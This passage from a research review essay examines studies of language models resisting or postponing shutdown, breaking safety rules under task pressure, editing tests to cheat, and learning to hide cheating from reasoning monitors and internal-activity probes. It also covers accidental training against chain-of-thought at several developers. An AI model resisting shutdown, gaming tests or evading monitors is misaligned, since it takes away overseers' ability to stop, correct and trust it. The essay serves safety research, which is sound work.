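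Some recent models still resist shutdown when they are warned of it but not told to allow it. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 in October 2026 and found that it interfered with the shutdown in 39% of runs after a warning alone and in 2% when told to allow it. Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań* describes a series of maths problems much like Palisade's.

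### Stop requests in ordinary programming work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tested models on ordinary programming work, a more usual assignment than arithmetic problems with a shutdown in the middle. They took records of such work, cut each one off at some point, inserted a request to stop and recorded what the model did next. The records came from two standard tests of programming ability, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with a coding assistant.

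Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each source. They made six kinds of shutdown request at ten points in each task or session, for 63,000 tests in total. One kind was a plain instruction to stop. Others cited a production failure, a cancelled task or a nearly exhausted budget. The model could stop, postpone or refuse, and it could first ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which showed whether the request came from the authorised operator. The researchers counted postponing, refusing or carrying on with the task as non-compliance.

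They also ran a smaller set of tests in which the request arrived as plain text with no signature to check. The last two columns give the share of replies that stopped, which is a fairer comparison between the two sets than the published non-compliance rates. Those rates rise sharply in the smaller set, from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench, but the scoring also changed. The smaller set counted every reply without a clear decision as non-compliance, while the main tests put empty and malformed replies in a separate category. All figures are percentages.

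| Model | Non-compliance, SWE-bench | Non-compliance, Terminal-Bench | Non-compliance, SWE-chat | Stopped, Terminal-Bench, signature check | Stopped, Terminal-Bench, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 73.9 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 71.5 | 93.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 94.1 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 98.8 | 96.0 |
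| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 99.4 | 92.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 96.3 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.9 | 77.0 |

Six of the seven models stopped less often when they couldn't check who was asking, and DeepSeek stopped more often. Some of what looks like resistance is therefore caution about the source of the request, which can guard against fake requests. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files and query results, Gemini obeyed 26 out of 32 and Grok obeyed 15. Qwen, the least compliant with genuine requests on Terminal-Bench, obeyed none.

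These rates are far below Palisade's, but they don't show that resistance has declined, because Palisade's models could reach the shutdown mechanism, while those in *ShutdownMod* could only answer a shutdown request. A model that persuaded its operator never to send a request would count as fully compliant. Newer models also vary in how often they comply. In a side test of 19 models with a single unsigned request, 15 failed to comply in at most 10% of cases, but Sonnet 5 failed in 44% and the small Qwen 3.5 9B in 78%.

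*ShutdownMod* confirms that models sometimes continue an unfinished task despite a genuine shutdown order. A second model sorted the non-compliant replies by their stated reason. In between a quarter and a third of them, the reason was that the task came first or was nearly finished. These replies make up about 0.2% of all replies on SWE-bench, 1% on Terminal-Bench and 0.5% on SWE-chat. In one case, Kimi confirmed that a request was genuine but still postponed stopping because its fix was complete but not yet submitted.

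Non-compliant replies after a successful signature check made up about 0.2% of all replies on SWE-bench, 0.4% on Terminal-Bench and 0.8% on SWE-chat. These figures may overstate resistance, because in 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies with a recorded reason, the model accepted the shutdown order in words but chose the command for postponing.

The theory also predicts that an agent with a task reward should have little reason to continue once nobody wants the work. In all three sources, non-compliance was lowest when the agent was told that the task had been cancelled, though the requests differed in other ways that may explain this. Such an agent should also resist more as it gets closer to finishing, because the reward it would lose by stopping is more certain. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the record to 1.2% in the last. On SWE-chat it stayed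 roughly flat, and on Terminal-Bench it peaked near the middle and then fell, partly because Qwen became less suspicious of the requests.

### Breaking rules to finish the job

The same conflict can arise between a task and a safety rule. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, gave language-model agents strict rules along with goals that were hard or impossible to achieve without breaking them. One agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without a flight, and found after several searches that the fastest train would arrive five hours late. The correct response in such a case was to explain that the task was impossible.

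The researchers adapted three existing tests of agents and added a medical scenario. They measured the share of applicable rules an agent satisfied at each step, averaged over the run. Under high pressure, this share fell in all five models. It dropped from 69.2% to 46.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 71.1% to 54.5% for GPT-4o, but only from 43.1% to 39.7% for Llama-3-70B. These rates may not carry over to current models, since the ones tested are older. In a preliminary study, runs of more than 50 steps and unreliable tools also reduced compliance, even without any added urgency.

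Jiang and Tang conclude that agents strategically give up safety to complete the task. GPT-4o's results fit that account, since its success rate rose from 60.9% to 69.0% as it broke more rules. But Gemini also broke more rules, and its success rate fell from 66.3% to 58.5%. Success rates rose in only two of the five models. Jiang and Tang also report that stronger reasoners produce more elaborate excuses, but GPT-4o scored the reasoning, including its own.

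They tried several remedies and favour pressure isolation, which keeps signs of urgency and failing tools away from the part of the agent that plans. The figures below are the share of rules satisfied under high pressure.

| Remedy | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 54.5% |
| State the rules prominently and repeatedly | 40.9% | 51.1% |
| Have the agent criticise its plan first | 33.4% | 52.9% |
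| Pressure isolation | 35.4% | 56.1% |

Isolation reduced the drop between low and high pressure in all three models tested. For Qwen, though, part of that reduction came from worse rule-keeping under low pressure, and repeating the rules worked better than isolation under high pressure. Isolation helped Gemini more, raising its share under high pressure from 46.8% to 55.8%. The gain for GPT-4o is too small to support the claim that perceived pressure drives the violations.

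### Reward, ambiguity, role-play and recognition of the test

Palisade suggested that resistance may come partly from reinforcement learning on maths and programming, which mainly rewards the correct final answer. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) says that a model rewarded strongly for reaching a goal may learn that getting round obstacles is useful. None of the three main studies observed or varied the training reward, so they can't test this explanation directly.

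Other kinds of training can produce the same arguments. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on texts in which an assistant defends its continued operation. One model, asked repeatedly for a short incident note, recommended keeping itself available through a migration because of the context it had built up. A model that cites unfinished work may therefore be imitating its training texts, without a task reward having taught it to do so.

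Two results bear more directly on the effect of reward. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues, which found that models expressed more desire to avoid shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback. That study used questionnaires, and the reward came from human preferences, not completed tasks. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 was more likely to break a promise when it believed that its grader wanted the task completed, but they didn't try to shut it down. A direct test would train copies of one model on different rewards, as Cullen and colleagues did with Thornley's reward for varying run length, and then interrupt them during real work.

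The Google DeepMind team blamed ambiguous instructions. The user had asked for the maths as well as the shutdown, and Gemini's reasoning suggested uncertainty about which mattered more. Ambiguity explains Gemini's results well, but it fits Grok 4's poorly because Grok 4 resisted more under the strictest wording. It also can't account for the models in *ShutdownMod* that confirmed an order to stop immediately and then put the task first.

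The two teams disagree less than press reports of a "survival drive" suggest. One of the Palisade researchers agreed that the resistance came largely from a drive to finish the task, and denied that Palisade had ever claimed otherwise. How reassuring this is remains in dispute. One view is that a goal given in the prompt can be overruled in the prompt, which would not work on an AI with a lasting goal of its own. The other is that a model that infers it can't finish if it is stopped is already reasoning as the theory predicts, and could reach the same conclusion about any task. An instruction about shutdown would then resolve only the conflict that its writer had anticipated. The experiments support the first view for the models and prompts tested. They provide little evidence about the second, which concerns tasks and more capable models that nobody has tested in this way.

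A model might also treat the shutdown as part of a story or puzzle. In 89% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite an advance instruction to allow shutdown, its output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again. This is equally consistent with a wish to survive and with role-play, since machines often plead for their lives in fiction, and none of these experiments distinguishes between the two explanations.

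Prompts that stress the goal can encourage models to resist shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes Google DeepMind research in which sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared without such language, which companies rarely use. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz used no such language and still saw models protect other models from shutdown, which neither goal-focused prompts nor self-preservation readily explains.

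A model that recognises a test might behave well for its examiners or resist because it thinks the puzzle calls for resistance, so recognition could push the results either way. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.79 even with the stop request included, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use in a separate collection, while both benchmarks scored about 0.95 or higher. Non-compliance on SWE-chat was between the rates for the two benchmarks, so there is no sign that models resist much more when the work looks real. But the scores measure how the transcripts looked to outside judges, which may differ from what the tested models believed.

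A model's written reasoning can't settle this because, as Anthropic cautions, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also describes how Hua and colleagues adjusted a specially trained model's internal activity so that the model behaved during a test as it did with real users. None of the shutdown studies has tried this method, which could separate the effect of recognising a test from the other explanations.

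Developers can decide where to put the stop mechanism without first settling the cause. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that an instruction, however firmly worded, is only one of the factors that influence a model's output, and that the output has no effect until a program carries it out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build shutdown controls that work outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent can't tamper with. In the maths test, the model had access to the mechanism that was supposed to stop it.

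## What happens when a monitor's verdict enters the reward

A developer can run a monitor on a separate system that the AI can't edit, as with a stop control. This protects the monitor's software, but the monitor can still become less accurate if its verdicts affect training, because training changes the behaviour the monitor has to judge. Most of the evidence concerns monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before its answer.

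### How a monitor differs from a penalty

A monitor works if people can learn from its verdicts whether harmful behaviour happened, whereas a penalty only has to make that behaviour rarer. Suppose the delivery robot writes down its reasoning before each trip, and a monitor checks it for signs that the robot is about to disable its stop button. The robot tampers with the button on 20% of trips. The monitor flags 95% of those trips and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

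The developer then starts deducting points for every flag. After more training, the robot tampers on only 10% of trips, but the monitor flags just 2% of those and none of the others.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trips with tampering | 20% | 10% |
| Trips the monitor flags | 23% | 0.2% |
| Trips with tampering that the monitor misses | 1% | 9.8% |
| Chance of tampering on a trip without a flag | 1.3% | 9.8% |

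The deduction worked as a penalty because it halved the tampering, but the monitor is now almost useless. A trip without a flag used to be very likely to be safe, whereas now the operator can infer almost nothing from the lack of a flag. A developer who looked only at the flags would think the problem had disappeared.

As with any penalty that depends on detection, a model still gains reward from tampering that goes undetected. Goodhart's law then applies to the monitor, which developers use to find out whether a model is exploiting its reward.

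*The Most Forbidden Technique*, an online essay, concludes from this that developers should train on a model's final output and never on the results of the technique they use to inspect the model, because that would train the model to defeat the technique. The same worry applies to detectors that read a model's internal activity.

### OpenAI's experiment of March 2025

The current policy of keeping reasoning out of the reward goes back largely to Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. They call reasoning monitorable if a reader can use it to predict some property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheats. A monitor can fail because the reasoning leaves out the relevant information, or because the monitor can't understand it.

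The researchers first used a monitor that had no part in the reward. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, read the transcripts while OpenAI trained what was then its most advanced model on programming tasks. The model in training had found two general ways to get credit without running all the tests. GPT-4o caught 95% of these cases when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions, and 60% when it saw only the actions and outputs. The researchers used its flags to find and fix faults in the training tasks.

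Since the monitor was so good at finding cheating, the researchers asked whether it could also suppress cheating. They trained a less advanced model on small programs in which some tests failed, and rewarded it for making every test pass. They instructed the model to leave the tests alone, but deliberately made it possible to edit them. This let them count cheating without relying on the monitor. A solution counted as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed at least one after the researchers undid the model's changes to them.

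One copy of the model was rewarded for passing the tests. It cheated more and more during training, and described its cheating so openly in its reasoning that the monitor caught nearly every case by halfway through. A second copy was rewarded only if it passed the tests and was not flagged by a GPT-4o monitor that saw only its reasoning. This copy produced more genuine solutions throughout training and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the share the monitor caught fell to almost zero.

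Early in training, when optimisation pressure was low, using the monitor in the reward clearly helped. The second copy solved more problems honestly than the first and cheated no more often. Stopping there would have produced a better model that was just as safe, but the researchers could recognise that point only because they had built tasks that let them count the cheating independently. In most real training, developers have no such count, so they cannot tell from a falling number of flags whether the model is improving or the monitor is failing.

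Baker and colleagues also tried using the monitor outside training, to filter solutions. Each copy kept producing solutions to a problem until one passed the monitor, up to a limit of 32. From about a quarter of the way through training, the share of accepted solutions that were cheats rose quickly for the copy trained against the monitor but stayed low for the other copy. By the middle of training, however, the other copy often failed to produce a solution that passed in 32 attempts. This is inconvenient, but a developer who sees repeated rejections at least knows that something is wrong.

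The monitor could not see the model's edits, which would have given it a much better chance of catching such simple cheating. More complicated cheating may require the model to reason explicitly, which would leave more for a monitor to find. Baker and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning.

"Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation" concludes that developers should leave a model's reasoning unrestricted and reserve it for monitoring, even if this makes the model somewhat less capable or more expensive to run. The paper calls this drawback a monitorability tax. Many researchers had thought it safer to score a model's individual steps than to score only its answer, since a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. The paper's experiment complicates that view, because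 a monitor's verdict on the reasoning is one way of scoring the steps.

In a later study, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) examined a small model that had learned to pass visible programming tests while avoiding a monitor's flags. The model cheated on 86.3% of problems, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. The researchers chose this version because it cheated often and escaped detection, so the figures are not typical. Further training restored part of the monitor's accuracy.

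### When only the answer is scored

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that hiding the reasoning from whatever computes the reward isn't always enough to prevent obfuscation, and identifies two causes.

Training that rewards safe-looking answers may also lead a model to write safe-looking reasoning, for two reasons. First, the same network writes both, so what it learns about answers may generalise to its reasoning. Second, the answer depends on the reasoning before it. Reasoning that looks safe may make a safe-looking answer more likely, and when that answer earns a reward, training reinforces the reasoning too.

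This second effect can arise even if no grader reads the reasoning. Suppose a model takes a shortcut on every task and mentions it in its reasoning half the time. A model that has just written about a shortcut is more likely to refer to it in the answer, where the grader can see it, so the grader approves 60% of the answers that follow a mention and 90% of the others, or 75% overall. A common training method compares each attempt with the average for the same prompt, then makes all of the attempt's text, including the reasoning, more or less likely. On average, attempts that mention the shortcut score 0.15 below that average and the others score 0.15 above it. The mentions therefore become rarer, although the model may take the shortcut as often as before.

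In principle, a developer could weaken the first effect by using separate networks for the reasoning and the answer, and the second by applying the reward for a safe-looking answer only to the answer's text. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* introduces two mitigations that address the two causes. Compared with regular training, they achieved a Pareto improvement in monitorability and task performance, meaning that at least one improved and neither got worse. So some of the damage can be avoided without sacrificing task performance, but this doesn't show that the reasoning still contains everything a monitor might need.

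Reasoning can also become uninformative when the reward includes no safety term. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained pairs of models on the same prompts, one with a reward that matched the instructions and the other with a flawed reward that favoured something else. Neither reward depended on the reasoning. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the reasoning and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task.

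The monitor's score below is the share of attempts it flagged from the model with the flawed reward, multiplied by the share of the other model's attempts it left unflagged. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags half of all attempts at random scores 0.25. The figures are averages over three base models.

| Task | What the flawed reward favoured | Outputs that did this | Monitor's score |
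|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.32 |
| Comparing two equally good answers | Preferring Gemini's answer to Claude's | 98% | 0.02 |
| Programming | Passing some tests but not all | 62% | 0.17 |

On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the flawed reward. The programming results varied widely between training runs, but in the other two tasks the models almost always did what the flawed reward favoured. In their reasoning, the models mostly continued to discuss the task as the prompt described it. Yan and Hewitt improved the monitor's results by describing the actual reward in the prompt during training.

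These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's experiment, in which the model with the flawed reward became more open about its cheating. The tasks may explain the difference. Editing a set of tests takes several deliberate steps, and a model is likely to write about them as it works them out. But a model can learn to write too much, or to favour one company's answers, as a simple habit, without forming a plan that a monitor could find.

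Other common practices can also affect the reasoning. Developers often reward shorter reasoning because it is cheaper. When Anwar and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-120B, its average monitorability on a set of science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48, on a scale from 0 to 4, after 200 training steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that scaling up training on final results could also make reasoning less readable. Earlier training methods relied mostly on data that people had written or judged, which did more to push models towards writing that people could follow.

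### Accidental grading at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Large developers have also let reasoning affect the reward by mistake. In 2026, OpenAI discovered that some of the language models grading its newer systems had been able to read those systems' reasoning. It found the errors by running a new automatic detection tool on past training. OpenAI reported that the errors affected 1.5% of training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

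OpenAI concluded that the mistake had probably done little harm. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards the graders gave, and a general measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no effect on this measure, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In further experiments, it deliberately graded reasoning and found no change in the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments involved more graded samples than any of the released models.

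Redwood Research mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of its extra concern about using the models. It still worried about rare but important statements. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the reward only in those cases. They would make up 15 in every million attempts across all of training. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while the general measure of monitorability stayed the same.

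Redwood's reviewer put the chance that the grading had suppressed evidence of this kind at very roughly 3%. Even if it had, a monitor would probably notice if the model set out to do something harmful, because the model's reasoning about its actions would be largely unaffected. The main loss would be missing a sign that the model had bad aims. Later models that learn from its outputs could also pick up the problem.

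These doubts are hard to dismiss because modern training is so large. Redwood's reviewer guessed that the whole process might involve ten trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. If 1.5% of them were affected and the reasoning changed the grader's verdict in 1% of those cases, training would have put pressure on the reasoning over the equivalent of 1.5 billion tokens. That could be more than in almost any published study of how quickly training damages monitorability. The reviewer also noted that OpenAI's case relies partly on trust and would not convince a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

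Anthropic made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this affected around 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and counts it as at least the second independent incident. Redwood's review of the OpenAI case gives the same figure for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood mainly criticises Anthropic's procedures, arguing that a company that can't be sure its training followed the plan can't expect others to trust its safety assessments, and that such errors could become more frequent as AI systems take over more of the development work.

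Google's case is the one with a clear measured loss. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present Google's safety work on its Gemini 4 Argon model, which included a study of a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the written reasoning. It was a small run and not part of any product. The detailed results are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

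| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the associated features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the reasoning did not mention would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46, while the number that it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the terms would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though it had grown.

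Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, which ordinary training on an imperfect reward could also explain.

### Why the outcomes differ

The most important difference is probably how much the reasoning affected the reward. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, a flag removed the whole reward, and this rule applied to every attempt. In Google's run, the penalty targeted shortcuts, so it acted on reasoning that mentioned one. The graders in OpenAI's accident could read the reasoning but seem to have scored the attempts much as they would have without it.

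Redwood Research assumes that training changes a model's reasoning in proportion to how much the reasoning affects the reward. If the reasoning changes the reward by only a ten-thousandth of the reward's normal variation, 10,000 attempts would change the reasoning about as much as one attempt in which the reasoning alone determined the reward. On this assumption, the share of affected attempts is a poor measure of the damage. Anthropic's 8% could be less harmful than OpenAI's 1.5% if the reasoning affected its graders' scores even less, or much more harmful if its graders gave lower scores for particular admissions.

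Proportional scaling remains an estimate, although Redwood's reviewer knew of no strong evidence against it. Different properties of reasoning may also change at different speeds. A model might keep explaining its calculations clearly long after it stops mentioning something graders dislike.

The models also had different opportunities to misbehave. Baker and colleagues set up their tasks so that cheating was easy and earned high reward, so training had plenty of undetected cheating to reinforce. A model that rarely misbehaves in training has little opportunity to learn to misbehave unnoticed.

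The results may differ partly because the two developers measured different things. Google could compare the reasoning with features of the solutions, so it could see the two diverge. OpenAI used a general measure, which might miss the disappearance of a rare topic. OpenAI's finding of no clear loss is therefore weaker evidence than Google's finding of a loss, even though OpenAI studied released models and Google studied a small experimental one.

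Models may also differ in how easily they can change what they write. Cheng points to a test called CoTControl, on which Gemini models show more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released before the test existed, scores highest of all. Such control might make a model respond faster to pressure on its reasoning. But this control can't fully explain Google's result, because the mentions held steady in the comparable run without the penalty.

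### What the developers do now

All three companies now treat grading a model's reasoning as something to avoid, though they have described their rules in different detail. OpenAI's researchers advised in 2025 against putting strong optimisation pressure on reasoning, and the company now has its automated system for catching accidental grading. Anthropic's cases were also unintended.

Google has explained its policy most fully. It does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and Dragan and Popa cite the accidental run as an example of why. Google also avoids training directly against its monitors or using their verdicts as a training signal, but it uses what they find to fix weaknesses in its training tasks, much as OpenAI did during its 2025 study.

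That practice keeps the verdict out of the reward but still lets it influence later training. If developers fix only the faults a monitor detects, the faults it misses remain, and a model can keep earning reward from them. Baker and colleagues describe this as a very slight evolutionary pressure and found no evidence that it did harm. A similar pressure arises when a company shows users a summary of the model's reasoning and then trains on which answers they prefer.

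The ban on direct grading therefore removes only one source of pressure. Redwood Research thinks campaigners and company staff would be wrong to focus on it too heavily, because training on earlier models' outputs and the side effects of scoring answers may matter more than a small amount of accidental grading. To watch for all of these at once, developers can measure misbehaviour in some of their tasks without using the reasoning, as Google did using features of its model's solutions, and check how much of that misbehaviour the monitor still catches.

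## When a safety signal can be trained on

A ban on including safety mechanisms in the training objective would rule out most safety training. Dai and colleagues, for example, trained a model against a learned estimate of harm, and human evaluators found the result less harmful. The online essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses the researcher Neel Nanda's point that all such training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and argues that developers should choose which proxies to train on and which to keep for checking. It also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that training against a detector of bad thoughts favours partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Researchers have begun to identify the conditions that determine which effect is stronger.

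### When two rewards conflict

Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, set out to predict when scoring a model's written reasoning will make that reasoning less useful to a monitor. They divide the reward into an output reward, which depends only on the final answer or action, and a reasoning reward, which depends only on the text the model writes beforehand. They assume that a model starts out writing down the important steps of a hard problem, as current models tend to do. The output reward favours whatever steps lead to a high-scoring answer. Monitoring suffers if text that describes those steps can't also earn a high reasoning reward.

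| Relation between the rewards | Example, where the output reward is for passing tests | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| In conflict | The model loses points for reasoning about cheating, but cheating passes the tests | Worse |
| Orthogonal (unrelated) | The model has to reason in capital letters | None |
| Aligned | The model gains points for sound steps, which also lead to better programs | Better |

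Capital letters do no harm because a model can describe a cheat in capitals as easily as in lower case.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the framework on two tasks, planting a hidden flaw in a program and tracking a series of coin flips. They classified several reasoning rewards, then trained models on each. Monitoring accuracy collapsed under the rewards classified as in conflict but held up under the others. In the coin task, one of the conflicting rewards was a length penalty, which made the reasoning so terse that a reader could no longer be sure what it referred to. The conflicting rewards were also harder to optimise, which may explain why some earlier experiments applied optimisation pressure to reasoning and found no harm to monitoring.

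Safety signals are harder to classify in advance than a rule about capital letters. When the delivery robot earns 9 for disabling its stop button and 7 for leaving it alone, a deduction for reasoning about disabling the button conflicts with the output reward. If a locked cover makes disabling the button impossible, the conflict disappears. The developer therefore has to know whether misbehaviour earns more reward, and developers often use a monitor because they don't know. The framework also doesn't cover reasoning that becomes uninformative when no reward depends on it, as happened in Yan and Hewitt's tests.

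### Penalties from a detector of internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that looks for a property such as deception in a network's internal activity. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) examined whether penalising what a probe detects makes a model honest or just harder to catch. They used programming problems in which the reward depended on tests the model could see, so it could score well by writing the expected answers into its program. The probe read the model's internal activity after a follow-up question about whether it had cheated, and its score reduced the reward:

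reward = test result − λ × probe's suspicion

Some models stayed honest, while others cheated undetected, either because they wrote something the probe misjudged or because their internal activity had changed. Models ended up honest when λ, the size of the penalty, was high enough and the limit on drift from the original model was strict enough. A likely reason is that the penalty outweighs the reward for detectable cheating, while the drift limit makes it harder to move to unfamiliar behaviour that the probe would miss.

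Probes could also stop working without any penalty, because ordinary training changed the internal activity they had been trained on. Leaving a probe out of the reward therefore doesn't guarantee that it stays accurate. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the penalty adds little to this kind of change, because it makes the text of an attempt less likely but doesn't directly specify how to change the activity behind the text.

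Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that answered without written reasoning, on harder programming problems, with ten runs per setting. The model's internal activity shifted further from what the probe could read when the monitor accounted for more of the reward. The correlation was only 0.24, so the monitor's share of the reward explains about 6% of the variation between runs. But the shift disappeared when they dropped flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them, which suggests that penalties contribute to it. The model still learned to cheat in some of those runs, because the probe missed some cheating from the start.

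### Accuracy before training and after it

The same experiments show why a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it will work as a penalty. In the programming task, a successful cheat earned a reward of 3.5. A monitor that catches 90% of cheats and deducts 3 for each one caught lowers the average to 0.8. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time and averaged about 1.25 after false alarms, so they earned more than cheating.

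Wong and colleagues simulated monitors like this by randomly flipping some correct verdicts. Simulated monitors with 90% and even 70% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors that had started out at least as accurate. A model can learn to repeat behaviour that a real monitor consistently misjudges, but it can't learn to exploit random mistakes.

The size of the penalty mattered here too. When penalties were light or rare, the model cheated anyway. Heavier and more frequent penalties suppressed more cheating, but under the harshest combination, 40% of runs broke down and produced only wrong answers. The model also cheated less on easier problems, presumably because honest attempts earned more. Without any monitor, it learned to cheat in every run on the hard problems, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest set.

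Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two other tasks. They used a stronger language model as judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier problems. This removed the extra sycophancy that training had caused in a medical chatbot and suppressed invented facts in short biographies. Their best probe, by contrast, barely reduced the invented facts. It caught only about 30% of those that emerged in training, compared with 68% of the examples used to build it.

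### Updating the detector

A probe can go out of date as the model changes, so a developer might keep retraining it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests such retraining under stronger pressure than a penalty in the reward would apply. The method directly adjusts the model to move its internal activity to the side of the probe's boundary that counts as harmless or honest.

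With a fixed probe, the model soon satisfied it completely but kept giving harmful answers. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmfulness fell. In a separate test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, the honesty score rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75, with no loss of general ability.

They then fitted new probes to the trained models to see whether the properties were still detectable. Each figure below is the chance that a new probe ranks a bad example above a good one, with 0.5 being no better than guessing.

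| Model and property | Original model | After training against an updated probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 |

This is good evidence against an absolute ban on training with such detectors, but it has limits. The new probes classified labelled examples similar to those used to train the earlier probes, which is easier than catching a model's own rare misbehaviour. The models trained for harmlessness also almost never refused harmful requests. They often misread them as innocent or produced broken text, because training with the probe discouraged bad answers without showing what a good one looks like.

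Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, protect the detector in another way, by running their probes on an unchanged copy of the original model as it reads what the trained model writes. Training can't weaken a probe by shifting the trained model's internal activity, although that model could still learn to write text that the copy misjudges. They used the probes to reward a model for retracting or correcting its own invented claims, and the complete system reduced such claims by 58%. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model inventing less in the first place. The rest depended on a second set of probes that found doubtful claims and prompted the model to fix them.

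### Paying for informative reasoning

Penalising a model for being flagged gives it a reason to look innocent. A developer can instead reward reasoning that lets a reader predict what the model will do, whether good or bad. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out what such a reward can achieve.

The argument starts from a limit on how much a monitor can gain by reading a model's reasoning. Let I be the amount of information that the reasoning adds, beyond the prompt, about the behaviour the monitor is looking for. Reading the reasoning can improve even an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I). If I is 0.005, for example, the improvement is at most 10 percentage points. Informative reasoning doesn't guarantee good monitoring, because the information may concern another aspect of the output, or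 the monitor may fail to understand it.

The experiments used three training tasks with deliberate loopholes. In a programming task, the model could pass by satisfying the two tests it was shown, even if it failed a third. In a maths task, any negative number counted as correct. The third task was to translate theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the reward depended only on whether the translation compiled.

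With the task reward alone, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply in the maths and Lean tasks, although the reward did not depend on the model's reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues also rewarded the model when the monitor judged it innocent, the monitor's accuracy fell further in all three tasks. In the programming task, the model cheated less for about 400 steps, then resumed cheating once it had learned to avoid detection.

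The reward for informative reasoning compares several attempts at the same prompt. Apart from an adjustment for the length of the output, it is

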